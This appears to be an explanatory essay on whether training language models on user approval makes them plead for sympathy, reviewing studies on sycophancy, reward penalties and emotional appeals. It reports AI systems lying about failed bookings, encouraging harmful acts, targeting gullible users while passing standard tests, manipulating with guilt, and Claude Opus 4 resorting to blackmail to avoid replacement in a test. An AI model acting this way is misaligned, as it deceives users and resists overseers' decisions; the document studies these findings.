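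Training has both raised and lowered sycophancy in other models. According to *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), sycophancy fell roughly tenfold when Meta updated the later training stages of Llama 3.1 to make Llama 3.3, but rose 3.6-fold between Mistral and Zephyr, which was built on Mistral. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a more controlled test with 40 reinforcement learning runs, half with a reward that emphasised particular values and half with one that suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, sycophancy was above the neutral baseline in 19 of the 20 runs with emphasis and below it in all 20 with suppression. Whether reinforcement learning raises or lowers sycophancy evidently depends on what it rewards.

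### From a hundred labels to a habit

Formatting is a more complete example, because Zhang and colleagues followed a bias from the labels through the reward model to the trained language model. They started with about 71,600 comparisons, after removing every answer that contained a bulleted or numbered list. They then added pairs that showed the same answer with and without a list, and always marked the version with the list as better.

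Before biased data was added, the reward model gave the higher score to the version with a list in 51% of matched pairs. Adding about 100 biased pairs (0.14% of the data) raised this to 71.5%, and adding about 500 (0.7%) raised it to 77.5%. These percentages measure how often the reward model favoured lists, not by how much, so they can't be used directly in the formula for the trained model.

Pleas are probably rare in preference data as well, so a reward model has few examples that could correct an error about them. A few hundred comparisons might be enough to teach it a preference for pleas. But Zhang and colleagues made the list win every comparison. If a plea won only 54% of its comparisons, 100 pairs would be far too few to distinguish the preference from chance.

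When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 with these reward models, it used more lists and bold type, even with the reward model whose training data contained none. The increase was larger when Llama 3 repeatedly wrote new answers for the reward model to score than when it learned from a single batch with the same number of prompts. The new answers gave it more chances to learn which features the reward model scored highly.

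### A penalty that cancels the growth

If a program can detect the unwanted behaviour, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that shows it. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest change that stops the behaviour from becoming more common. Among all models that show the behaviour no more often than the starting model, they choose the one closest to the result of ordinary training. It turns out to be the model that training would produce with a penalty of

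$$\lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m^1_\beta(x)}{m^0_\beta(x)}\right\}$$

Here $m^1_\beta$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers that show the behaviour, and $m^0_\beta$ is the average over those that don't. In the basic example, where pleas have an advantage of 0.2 and all else is equal, the penalty is exactly 0.2 and pleas stay at 1%.

With the mixture of mild and heavy-handed pleas, the penalty at a pressure of 10 is about 0.39, even though pleas earn a lower reward on average. A developer who looked only at average scores would see no need for a penalty. The penalty also doesn't remove the pleas that the starting model already makes.

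Shapira and colleagues didn't test their formula, though they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a single penalty that holds the average constant. Both versions rely on the detector, so if it recognises only obvious pleas, training will favour the ones it misses.

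### Engagement and approval may pull in opposite directions

The sign of the reward gap depends on what the reward measures. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a chatbot's plea raised engagement but lowered approval. Together with the theorem, this suggests that training on engagement should make pleas more common, while training on considered approval (ratings people give after some thought) should make them rarer.

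Two copies of the same model could end up pleading at very different rates if one were trained on engagement and the other on considered approval. If engagement gave pleas an advantage of 0.2 and considered approval gave them a disadvantage of 0.2, then after training at a pressure of 10, the first copy would plead in 7% of answers and the second in 0.14%. The first would plead about 50 times as often.

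*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at the companion app Chai trained reward models on user engagement. They labelled replies automatically according to what users did next. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message. They then used the reward model to choose the best of four candidate replies. With the most successful reward models, conversations became up to 70% longer and user retention rose by more than 30%.

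Under this labelling rule, a plea would count as a success even if the user answered "I said I'm leaving", so the labels could reward pleas that users only tolerated. But longer conversations don't show that the chatbot pleaded more. Among the five companion apps that used manipulative farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, Chai had the lowest rate. This counts somewhat against the prediction, although the app may have changed its training since 2023.

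*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that heavy users' conversations went on more than 50% longer after a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience than after other messages. Such claims could make a plea for sympathy more believable, and a reward based on conversation length might encourage both the claims and the pleas. The logs can't establish cause, since people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have prompted the claims.

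The prediction about approval is also uncertain. People may give a quick thumbs-up at the end of a chat out of the same politeness that keeps them talking. If so, training on those ratings could favour pleas just as training on engagement does.

### Where the simple model fails

Answers with pleas usually differ from other answers in other ways too. For example, a model might plead mostly when it has failed at a task. If those answers lost 0.5 points for their mistakes, the 0.2 advantage from pleading would become a net disadvantage of 0.3, and pleas would fall from 1% to 0.05% at a pressure of 10. If pleas instead came mostly in answers that raters liked for their friendliness, a model could learn to plead even though no rater liked pleas. Theorem 1 still holds in both cases because it uses each answer's total reward, but a prediction based only on the plea's effect would be wrong.

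The correlation between reward and quality can also change during training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into real quality and a spurious feature that people happened to reward. Strong optimisation can raise the spurious part at the expense of quality. In one of the paper's examples, it lowers the share of truly acceptable answers, even though the reward had seemed to predict acceptability.

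**Behaviours the model never tries.** The formula multiplies the starting probability, so a behaviour that starts at zero stays there, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes. Language models give almost any text some probability, but it may be too small for training to reinforce the behaviour. If a model pleads once in a million answers, a training run that samples 100,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no pleas. Fine-tuning on examples that contain pleas would remove this protection by making pleas more common.

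The calculations assume that the reward model has learned people's preferences correctly, but Shapira and colleagues show how much error their argument can tolerate. If every win probability lies between 10% and 90%, and the reward model is off by an average of 1 percentage point in comparisons between pleading and plain answers, the mean reward gap could be up to 0.11 smaller than people's choices imply. A bias of 0.15 would still leave a gap that favours pleas. With an average error of 2 points, the gap could be up to 0.22 smaller, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that a bias of 0.15 leaves a gap favouring pleas.

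Errors tend to matter more as training continues, because the model moves towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Raychev and colleagues trained a story-writing model against one AI judge and checked its progress with a larger one. In one run, the larger judge's rating of the stories rose to 803 and then fell to 501.

Judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but training with judges that answered directly produced higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Those ratings came from the larger judge, which is also a model trained on Reddit votes, so they don't establish what human readers would prefer. Still, a reward model that predicts human choices well on ordinary answers could badly misjudge pleas for sympathy once training starts to produce them.

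## Have models trained on approval learned to ask for sympathy?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. In the closest published experiments, researchers trained models on approval signals and found more encouragement of harmful plans, more lies, a more cheerful tone and more goodbyes, but they didn't count pleas for sympathy. Some chatbots do plead or express distress, but in the best-known cases other explanations fit at least as well as approval training.

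### Thumbs-up from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports the fullest experiment on training with user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta that had already had safety training. They trained it in rounds, with other language models playing the users.

1. The chatbot held thousands of conversations. Each began from a situation that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, and there were about 128,000 situations in all.
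2. A simulated user scored each conversation. The top sixteenth got a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down.
3. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization made answers like the approved ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. It doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits the feedback that companies get from users for free.
4. The updated chatbot started the next round.

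The conversations took place in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal | Support for the wish | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Not mentioning the error | To report a successful booking, or to talk the user out of the trip |
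| Advice on an action | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To play down the risks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | A user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers because the original model had mostly behaved well, though it already agreed too readily about politics, and because the best-scoring answers often went against its safety training. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour, so the result isn't limited to one small model.

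The encouragement is an extreme form of sycophancy and the other behaviours are lying or steering, so none of them is sympathy bait. The booking setting comes closest to a situation where a chatbot might plead, since it has failed at its task and could ask the user to be understanding. But users tended to mark the chatbot down when it mentioned an error, and a plea would have drawn attention to the failure, while a lie hid it. Pleas may be rare in general because, as here, a model can often win approval more easily in some other way.

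The lack of pleas in the results isn't strong evidence that the chatbot never made any. Williams and colleagues used a language model to check the conversations for particular harmful behaviours, and pleading isn't among those they report.

### When only a few users reward the behaviour

At first, every simulated user gave feedback that the chatbot could exploit. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic, especially in therapy conversations, where many real people would value a hard truth. They therefore mixed users whose background notes suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot with users whose notes suggested they were independent. Only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement.

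Even when gullible users made up 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else proper advice. It didn't need to be told who was gullible. The result held when the notes differed in other ways, so any recognisable difference between the groups may be enough for the chatbot to tell them apart.

Even 2% could matter, because 2% of 10,000 conversations is 200 examples. In the experiment on formatting, about 100 biased comparisons were enough to make a reward model favour lists.

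The outlook for sympathy bait is somewhat worse if a model can recognise which users respond to pleas, because it can learn to plead with those users even if pleas lower average approval. If it can't tell its raters apart, pleas become more common only if they raise average approval. Suppose 2% of users like pleas enough to give them a reward advantage of 0.2, and everyone else dislikes them by the same amount. At an optimisation pressure of 30, the amplification formula implies that pleas would rise from 1% to 80% of answers to the first group and almost disappear for the rest. Across all users, the share of answers with pleas would rise only from 1% to 1.6%, which a company could easily overlook.

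Hired raters are harder to target. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. The exception is when annotators chat with the model and reveal something about themselves.

### Why ordinary tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots through two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Scores often didn't change, even for chatbots whose users had all been gullible. The chatbot trained with 2% gullible users scored no differently from the original model. The test questions didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. A chatbot that pleaded only with lonely users would also do well on a test of ordinary questions.

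Two attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. In one, the researchers added existing safety data to the training data, in some runs as much as 75% of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the scores on standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

Before training, they also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and began steering users away from booking. Similarly, a filter that caught only blatant pleas for sympathy might leave a model that still makes subtle ones.

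The users in these experiments were language models following prompts that the researchers had written. Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback in some settings doesn't represent real users in general, and they describe the set-up for advice on an action as unrealistic. But they say their argument holds even if only a small minority of real people give feedback like this. Some mistakes don't depend on a vulnerable minority, because no user can see that a hidden booking tool has failed.

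A trial with real users would have been expensive, and ethically doubtful because the topics included drugs and theft. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

That reply is convincing for agreement and hidden failures, since there is separate evidence that people reward both, but it is less convincing for sympathy bait. The simulation shows how quickly a model can learn what its users reward, but the researchers chose the rewarded behavior in advance. No one yet knows whether even 2% of real users would reward a plea.

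### What real users rewarded

Han and colleagues avoided this problem by using hearts from real users of Meta's chatbot. They trained three versions of the same model on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, changing only the weight on hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from the public.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
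|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 1.00 to 1.28 hearts per thousand messages, but the chatbot became noticeably more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, it replied to a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting.

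This experiment is the closest to a direct test of sympathy bait, because real people supplied the approval. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a plea for sympathy would also seem most natural. But the researchers counted goodbyes and did not count pleas. They examined tone by reading examples and running software that classifies text as positive or negative.

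The goodbyes suggest that approval can teach a model to end conversations. The chatbot trained on hearts tried to do this, unlike companion apps that beg users to stay. In its training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Feedback given as people leave might favour a tender farewell, perhaps even "I'll miss you", but it does little to encourage a model to say "Please don't leave".

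Meta's later work on companion characters would be an even better place to look for pleas. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model trained on those choices provided the main reward. Meta also predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting, and used the predictions to choose fine-tuning examples.

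Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement in week-long trials. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% between the first version and the last. Nie and colleagues also tracked emojis, lecturing, needless refusals and several other features, but their list doesn't include pleas for sympathy. They did watch for overused phrases such as "I feel like...", so counting common pleas would have taken little extra work.

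One of their failures shows that approval can rise while engagement falls. In the twelfth version, the reward model scored the new replies higher than the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual 50–65%. Emoji use jumped, but users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. After that, the team treated any win rate above 65% as a warning that the model was exploiting the reward model instead of improving.

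Researchers still mostly discuss the side effects of user feedback as sycophancy. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (September 2026) does too, but it proposes predicting several user behaviours separately instead of a single reaction. That could help expose pleas for sympathy, for instance if users kept writing back but seemed less satisfied.

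### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving user feedback is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on April 24 and 25, 2025. By April 27, the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI only partly blames user feedback. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

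Thumbs data could have contributed in two ways. It sometimes favours agreeable answers, and adding any new reward reduces the influence of existing ones. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Approval also helped the update through testing. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the positive numbers. Using approval to check a model trained on approval has a serious weakness, because the check may miss faults that people like.

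The update reportedly flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The emotions were the user's, so the episode concerns sycophancy and not sympathy bait. It also wasn't an experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

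Complaints from later users don't settle the question either. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Users complained of constant praise and agreement, and some thought that closing offers such as "Would you like me to..." were meant to keep them engaged. But the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they could easily have missed complaints about pleading.

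### Warmth without approval

A model can also become more emotional without any approval signal. Ibrahim and colleagues made their five models warmer by training them to imitate rewritten answers, without using ratings or a reward model.

The paper's summary gives an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the averages in its results are smaller. Errors rose by 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The increase reached 11 points when users stated a false belief and 12.1 when they also expressed an emotion, so the summary's range describes the harder cases better than the typical one.

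Warmth itself seems to cause the extra errors. When the researchers trained two of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same answers, the effect ranged from a 3-point rise in errors to a 13-point fall. Telling a model to be warm, without any training, had an effect similar to warmth training but weaker and less consistent. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge.

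The warmth was directed at the user, so these results can't show how often a model will plead for itself. However, they show that a change in emotional style isn't evidence of approval training. A developer could produce a pleading companion chatbot without using any ratings, by fine-tuning it on romantic dialogues full of lines like "don't leave me."

### Four explanations for a plea

When a chatbot does plead, there are at least four possible reasons.

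| Explanation | How the plea arises | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The model continues text as a desperate person or a fictional robot might | Pleas appear before the model has had any training as an assistant |
| Assigned character | The model plays a part in which pleading makes sense | Pleas stop when the character is removed |
| Deliberate design | The developer asks for pleas or supplies examples of them | Instructions, training examples or company documents |
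| Approval training | People rated pleas highly | Pleas become more common during training on ratings |

These can work together. Imitation, for instance, may supply the occasional pleas that training on approval then strengthens.

Asking the model for its reasons wouldn't help much. When Williams and colleagues let their trained chatbots reason before answering, the chatbots nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although training had rewarded that advice for winning approval. A model that pleads for sympathy could give an equally misleading explanation of why it does so.

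Some of the pleading farewells in the audit of companion apps could have come from models playing an assigned character, since the researchers sometimes talked to popular characters. Models could also have learned to plead by imitating the many painful goodbyes in human text.

De Freitas and colleagues write that some messages "seemed designed to elicit guilt", but the wording of a message can't show whether anyone planned it. The absence of such messages on the wellness app Flourish doesn't show this either, since it could reflect different instructions, characters or training.

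Approval training is the weakest of the four explanations, because a similar plea made people more inclined to quit the app. Training on engagement is more plausible, because the plea prolonged conversations. However, Chai did train on engagement, and its low rate counts against this explanation.

**Claude Opus 4.** Anthropic released this model in May 2025 with a system card, a report on its safety and abilities, which describes a test where Claude worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Claude read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it, and was instructed to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It often resorted to blackmail when the scenario left it almost no other way to avoid replacement. When it had more options, it strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

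The assigned role probably explains much of this, because the instructions gave Claude goals and the emails described a threat to them. Claude was also likely imitating fiction, which has many machines that don't want to be switched off. Anthropic had no obvious reason to design a model that begs for its survival, but training Claude to behave ethically could explain why it preferred asking to threatening.

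Approval training is harder to connect to the case. The pleas went to imaginary managers who weren't rating anything, and ordinary raters presumably seldom see a model in that position. A plea to keep a system running also differs from sympathy bait attached to a piece of work, and it may use arguments instead of appeals to pity.

In August 2025, users shared screenshots of Google's Gemini calling itself a disgrace after failing at coding tasks. This is closer to sympathy bait because the distress was about Gemini, which had produced the work, and appeared alongside that work.

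Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (*Gemma Needs Help*, 2026) tested for this kind of distress and found emotional instability in Google's Gemini and Gemma models but not in the other families they examined. They also compared the finished versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo with their base models, which had learned to continue text but hadn't yet been trained as assistants. The base models expressed distress about equally often. Further training made Gemma express substantially more distress and made Qwen and OLMo express less.

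Imitation therefore explains why all three models could sound distressed, and something in Gemma's later training explains why it did so more often. Ratings, the example answers used in fine-tuning, or both may have contributed, but comparing base and finished models can't separate their effects. In three other small models, most of the sycophancy was already present before they trained on preference data.

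Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma directly on just 280 preference pairs. In their tests, the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss of ability. So training on preference data can remove distress as well as reinforce it. The researchers still think fixing the earlier training would be much better than patching the finished model.

### Does a model use guilt when it wants to persuade?

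A model might appeal to emotion to persuade someone as well as to win approval. Google DeepMind has tested what a model does when it has someone to persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards.

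In every conversation, the model had a hidden goal, such as turning the participant against a policy. Some versions were also told to use specific manipulative tactics. The others were given no tactics and were told not to deceive people or invent facts.

The researchers looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or vilifying another group
- casting doubt on other people or institutions
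- casting doubt on the participant's own perceptions
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Guilt here means making people feel that they have done wrong or would cause harm by not acting. The list doesn't include pity for the AI. "I'm afraid they'll replace me" might count as guilt if it implied that a low rating would be cruel, but a simple expression of sadness probably wouldn't.

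In the policy conversations, the only ones in which the researchers counted manipulative tactics, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one when it was told to use them, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal of persuading someone. Guilt was among the three most common tactics, along with fear and blaming others. In a separate set of conversations with simulated participants, the rate was 1.9% when Gemini's task was just to help someone decide. Gemini evidently can appeal to guilt without being told to, but having the goal of persuading someone seems to make manipulation much more likely.

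These rates are approximate because a language model counted the cases. Its results matched experts' judgments on 94.8% of clear examples, but matched ordinary human judges' on only 57.3% of a harder set.

Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear. Akbulut and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, and the model could have used guilt because participants were already resisting.

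The participants' ratings of the model are more relevant to approval. In the policy conversations, the instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative tactics, but the average helpfulness rating was almost the same with the instructions (4.24 out of 5) as without them (4.25). So was the average enjoyment rating (4.09 and 4.08). Participants did rate the instructed model a little less balanced (3.50 against 3.70).

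These averages combine guilt with other tactics, so they could hide an effect of guilt alone. But if they are a fair guide, training on the helpfulness ratings would put little pressure on the model to use such tactics more or to stop using them.

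## When is an emotional appeal a fair part of an answer?

An emotional appeal is a fair part of an answer when the emotion bears on what the person asked for. Comfort is useful to someone who is grieving, and a charity letter has to convey real suffering, but an appeal for sympathy doesn't correct an arithmetic error. A rater who followed this principle would reward kindness in many tasks and give no credit for sympathy bait. A company that penalised all emotion would also discourage kindness that helps people.

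### A plea can be true and still irrelevant

Logicians have traditionally treated the appeal to pity as a fallacy. In a textbook on critical thinking, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2005) argues that whether it is fallacious depends on the question at issue. Every kind of conversation has a purpose, and an argument is relevant if it helps achieve that purpose. A plea can feel very important to the listener without helping to settle the question.

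In one of Walton's examples, a student who missed a test cries and begs for another chance, saying that failure will ruin her life and that her two children are ill. A doctor's note about her own illness would be relevant, but this story isn't, because the professor's job is to grade everyone's work on its merits. The same appeal can become relevant when the question changes. A defendant's miserable life is not evidence of whether they committed a crime, but it can bear on the sentence once a court has found them guilty.

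The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction. Sympathy may be a good reason to do something, but it is generally not evidence that anything is true. This distinction is hard to apply to ratings because giving five stars can help someone, but the stars are also supposed to report what the rater believes about the work.

A Victorian case closely resembles sympathy bait. In 1860 the novelist William Makepeace Thackeray, who edited a magazine, published a letter that had arrived with some poems. In it, a governess wrote that she was supporting a sick mother and several younger siblings. She asked Thackeray to "cast a kind glance over my poem", but nothing in the letter changed how good the poems were.

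Walton sees the governess's letter as a model of the fallacy. Hansen (2000), in *Logic and Misery*, a review of Walton's earlier book on pity, isn't sure the governess reasoned badly. Her need is relevant to Thackeray as a human being who could help her, though not as an editor judging poetry. Hansen thinks this double role explains why such letters make people uncomfortable. In principle, the duty to help could even outweigh the duty to judge fairly, if the consequences of not helping were awful enough.

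For ratings, the disagreement makes little practical difference. Thackeray could have turned down the poems and sent the governess some money. A customer who feels sorry for a freelancer can likewise leave a tip and an honest score. An inflated score also helps the freelancer, but it misleads everyone who relies on the ratings. When the author is a language model, an inflated score may not help anyone, and it still ends up in the training data.

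### When comfort is the task

When someone writes that their father has just died and they don't know how to get through the funeral, comfort is part of the task. A bare checklist of arrangements would leave out much of what they need, so a rater who prefers a gentler reply is judging the quality of the answer.

The reply can still go wrong if it focuses on the assistant's own feelings. A grieving person who reads "I feel so helpless that I can't do more for you" may feel they have to comfort the assistant. Research on consolation counts this kind of self-focus as a fault. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people try to comfort an AI that played someone with troubles such as a lost job or a relative's cancer. A language model then scored the conversations, adding points when people encouraged their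 partner to say more, validated feelings or showed understanding, and subtracting points when they gave unsolicited advice, dismissed feelings or talked about themselves.

In a follow-up experiment, 150 other people compared pairs of these conversations and judged which one showed better empathic communication. They picked the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point, 73% when they differed by five, and 93% when they differed by ten.

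These raters were answering a question about empathy, so the result is better evidence that people can recognise it than that they want it in every answer. No single part of the score predicted their choices, so the experiment can't show that they penalised self-focus in particular. But it does suggest that raters can judge tone fairly consistently when that is their task.

Advice is a less obvious case than grief, because the content matters more. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* reports an experiment that kept the content nearly constant. Its 200 participants saw original replies beside more receptive rewrites, and both versions told the person asking for advice that they were in the wrong.

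The rewrites raised the average quality rating by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale for human replies and by 0.13 for model replies. Participants also thought the asker would be more likely to listen to the rewritten version. Advice is of little use if the asker doesn't listen to it, so this is a reason to count tone as part of its quality. But the experiment measured only what participants expected, and the rewrites may also have been more fluent.

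The same researchers ran the more receptive replies through standard measures of social sycophancy, which are based on features such as validation and a positive tone. These rewrites scored as more sycophantic than the originals, although the verdict had stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. Efforts to detect sympathy bait could easily have the same problem, since a crude detector of emotional appeals might flag "I'm so sorry about your father".

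Tone and content aren't always easy to separate. The researchers measured whether models went easier on users who told their own side of a story than on the same people described by a neutral narrator. On their scale, 0.5 means no difference. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56, so it began to favour the user. When it wrote its answer first and then revised only the tone, it scored 0.48. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed a similar pattern.

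### Real need and a wrong sum

Suppose a user asks for a letter to raise money for famine relief. Walton describes one that names a starving child, shows her picture and explains that she will die without help. The reader has to decide whether to give, and the emotion helps them understand how bad the situation is. In *The Place of Emotion in Argument*, a 1995 review of another of Walton's books, Deigh goes further and argues that describing wretched circumstances without feeling would mislead people. A rater should therefore prefer a moving letter to a flat one, other things being equal.

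An emotional appeal also has to be true, not just relevant. In 1990 a young Kuwaiti woman named Nayirah told a committee of the US Congress that Iraqi soldiers had taken babies out of incubators and left them to die. As Hansen recounts, she later turned out to be the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador, and a public relations firm had orchestrated her testimony, which people now believe was false. If true, her story would have been relevant to a decision about war.

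Deigh distinguishes inflated emotion from misplaced emotion. A defence lawyer who exaggerates a client's illness to keep them out of prison inflates the court's sympathy, though illness is a relevant consideration. A lawyer who describes the hard lives of the client's ancestors misplaces it, because their lives have no bearing on the sentence. Someone has to check the facts to catch an inflated appeal, but a misplaced one is irrelevant even if every word is true.

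Sympathy bait is misplaced in an answer because it has no bearing on whether the answer is correct. Suppose someone asks for 15% of 240, and an assistant answers 34, then adds that it has been struggling lately and would hate to let anyone down again. The right answer is 36, so a rater can mark 34 wrong without knowing whether the assistant is really struggling.

In Walton's approach, people identify the type of conversation before they judge an appeal. Deigh objects that people can assess the claims and reasoning in advertisements and newspaper columns without being in a conversation with the author. Raters are in much the same position, and can usually skip the classification because the user's request makes the answer's purpose clear. Classification matters more when a request is vague, such as "write something about an android", where the android's fear could be the whole point.

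*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on how Claude should behave, similarly says that Claude should appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This rules out appeals that are exaggerated or have no bearing on the question. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match this aim.

### Could a penalty hide real distress?

Marking down every answer in which a model expresses distress would be a simpler rule, but training acts on what a model writes. The model would learn to leave out mentions of distress, whether or not anything else about it changed.

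One practical drawback of training a model not to sound distressed is that it can hide problems. When Gemini called itself a disgrace after failing at coding tasks, the outbursts were at least a sign that something was wrong. Soligo and colleagues' training almost eliminated such outbursts in Gemma, but a developer can't tell from the drop alone whether the training removed the cause or only the words. A model that has learned never to sound troubled might also stop mentioning that it is stuck.

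The other harm is moral, and it depends on whether an AI system could have feelings that matter. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, imagine a company whose digital assistants are sentient and want time to rest. The company finds them more useful if they hide this, so it designs them to sound cheerful to users about working 168 hours a week, even though they are miserable. A rating system that penalized every complaint could produce the same result without anyone intending it.

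Anthropic seems to share part of this worry. Its constitution says that if Claude has something like emotions, it should be able to express them in suitable contexts, and that Anthropic particularly wants to avoid Claude systematically masking negative states. Anthropic also expects Claude to show the restraint of a good professional much of the time. Its announcement of the document, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that Anthropic generally prefers broad principles to strict rules because people or models can apply rules badly in situations that nobody anticipated. A ban on all expressions of distress looks like such a rule.

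### Emotions that fit the facts

Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose that AI systems should evoke emotional reactions that fit their actual capacities and moral status (whether and how much they matter for their own sake). People's reactions can fail to fit in three ways.

- They overshoot when they feel more for a system than it warrants. A parent might spend money on a chatbot companion that should have paid for a child's dental care.
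- They undershoot when they feel too little. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a program with the inner life of a human adult that wants to live, but whose only way of saying so is "Deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks. Continue? Y/N".
- They may also respond with the wrong emotion, for instance by taking misery for contentment.

If no current system has feelings, sympathy bait from a chatbot clearly overshoots, meaning it draws more emotion than the system warrants. A disclaimer might not fix this. Schwitzgebel and Sebo point out that someone could believe a label saying "I am not sentient" and still respond emotionally to an expressive face and voice. They make an exception for fiction and role-play, as long as people's ordinary attitudes return afterwards.

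The proposal is hard to apply because experts disagree about which systems, if any, have moral status. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that designers convey this uncertainty, for example by training a chatbot to say that nobody knows whether it matters morally and to explain why. By that standard, "I'm afraid they'll replace me" is a poor choice of words because it states something uncertain as fact.

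A model's statements about its own feelings are weak evidence of what it feels, if anything. Models learn to write from people, who often describe fear and sadness, and later training rewards some self-descriptions over others. Anthropic says in Claude's constitution that it doesn't treat Claude's reports about its own consciousness as evidence of whether Claude is conscious, because Claude's training data, including the constitution itself, influences those reports. Claims of contentment from a model trained to sound content are no better as evidence than pleas of distress.

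This is a reason for training neither to reward pleas nor to punish them. Rewarding them makes a real cry for help harder to tell from a habit that earned high ratings, while punishing them may prevent a real one from ever appearing. The least damaging policy is probably to let pleas make no difference to the score. A penalty that just cancels the advantage of pleading would do this, but a larger one would train pleas away.

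A rater can still mark an answer down if a plea makes the useful part hard to find or pressures the reader, as the companion apps' farewells did. Those are faults whatever the author feels. Some honest expressions of distress will therefore lose points, which is a good reason for developers to have another way to learn about them.

### A test for raters

The principle of relevance can become a short procedure.

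1. Say in a few words what the person asked for.
2. Read the answer without the emotional passage. If it does the job equally well, give it the score it would get without that passage, unless the passage does some harm of its own.
3. If the answer is worse without the passage, check whether the emotion is honest and in proportion. If it is, give credit for what it adds.
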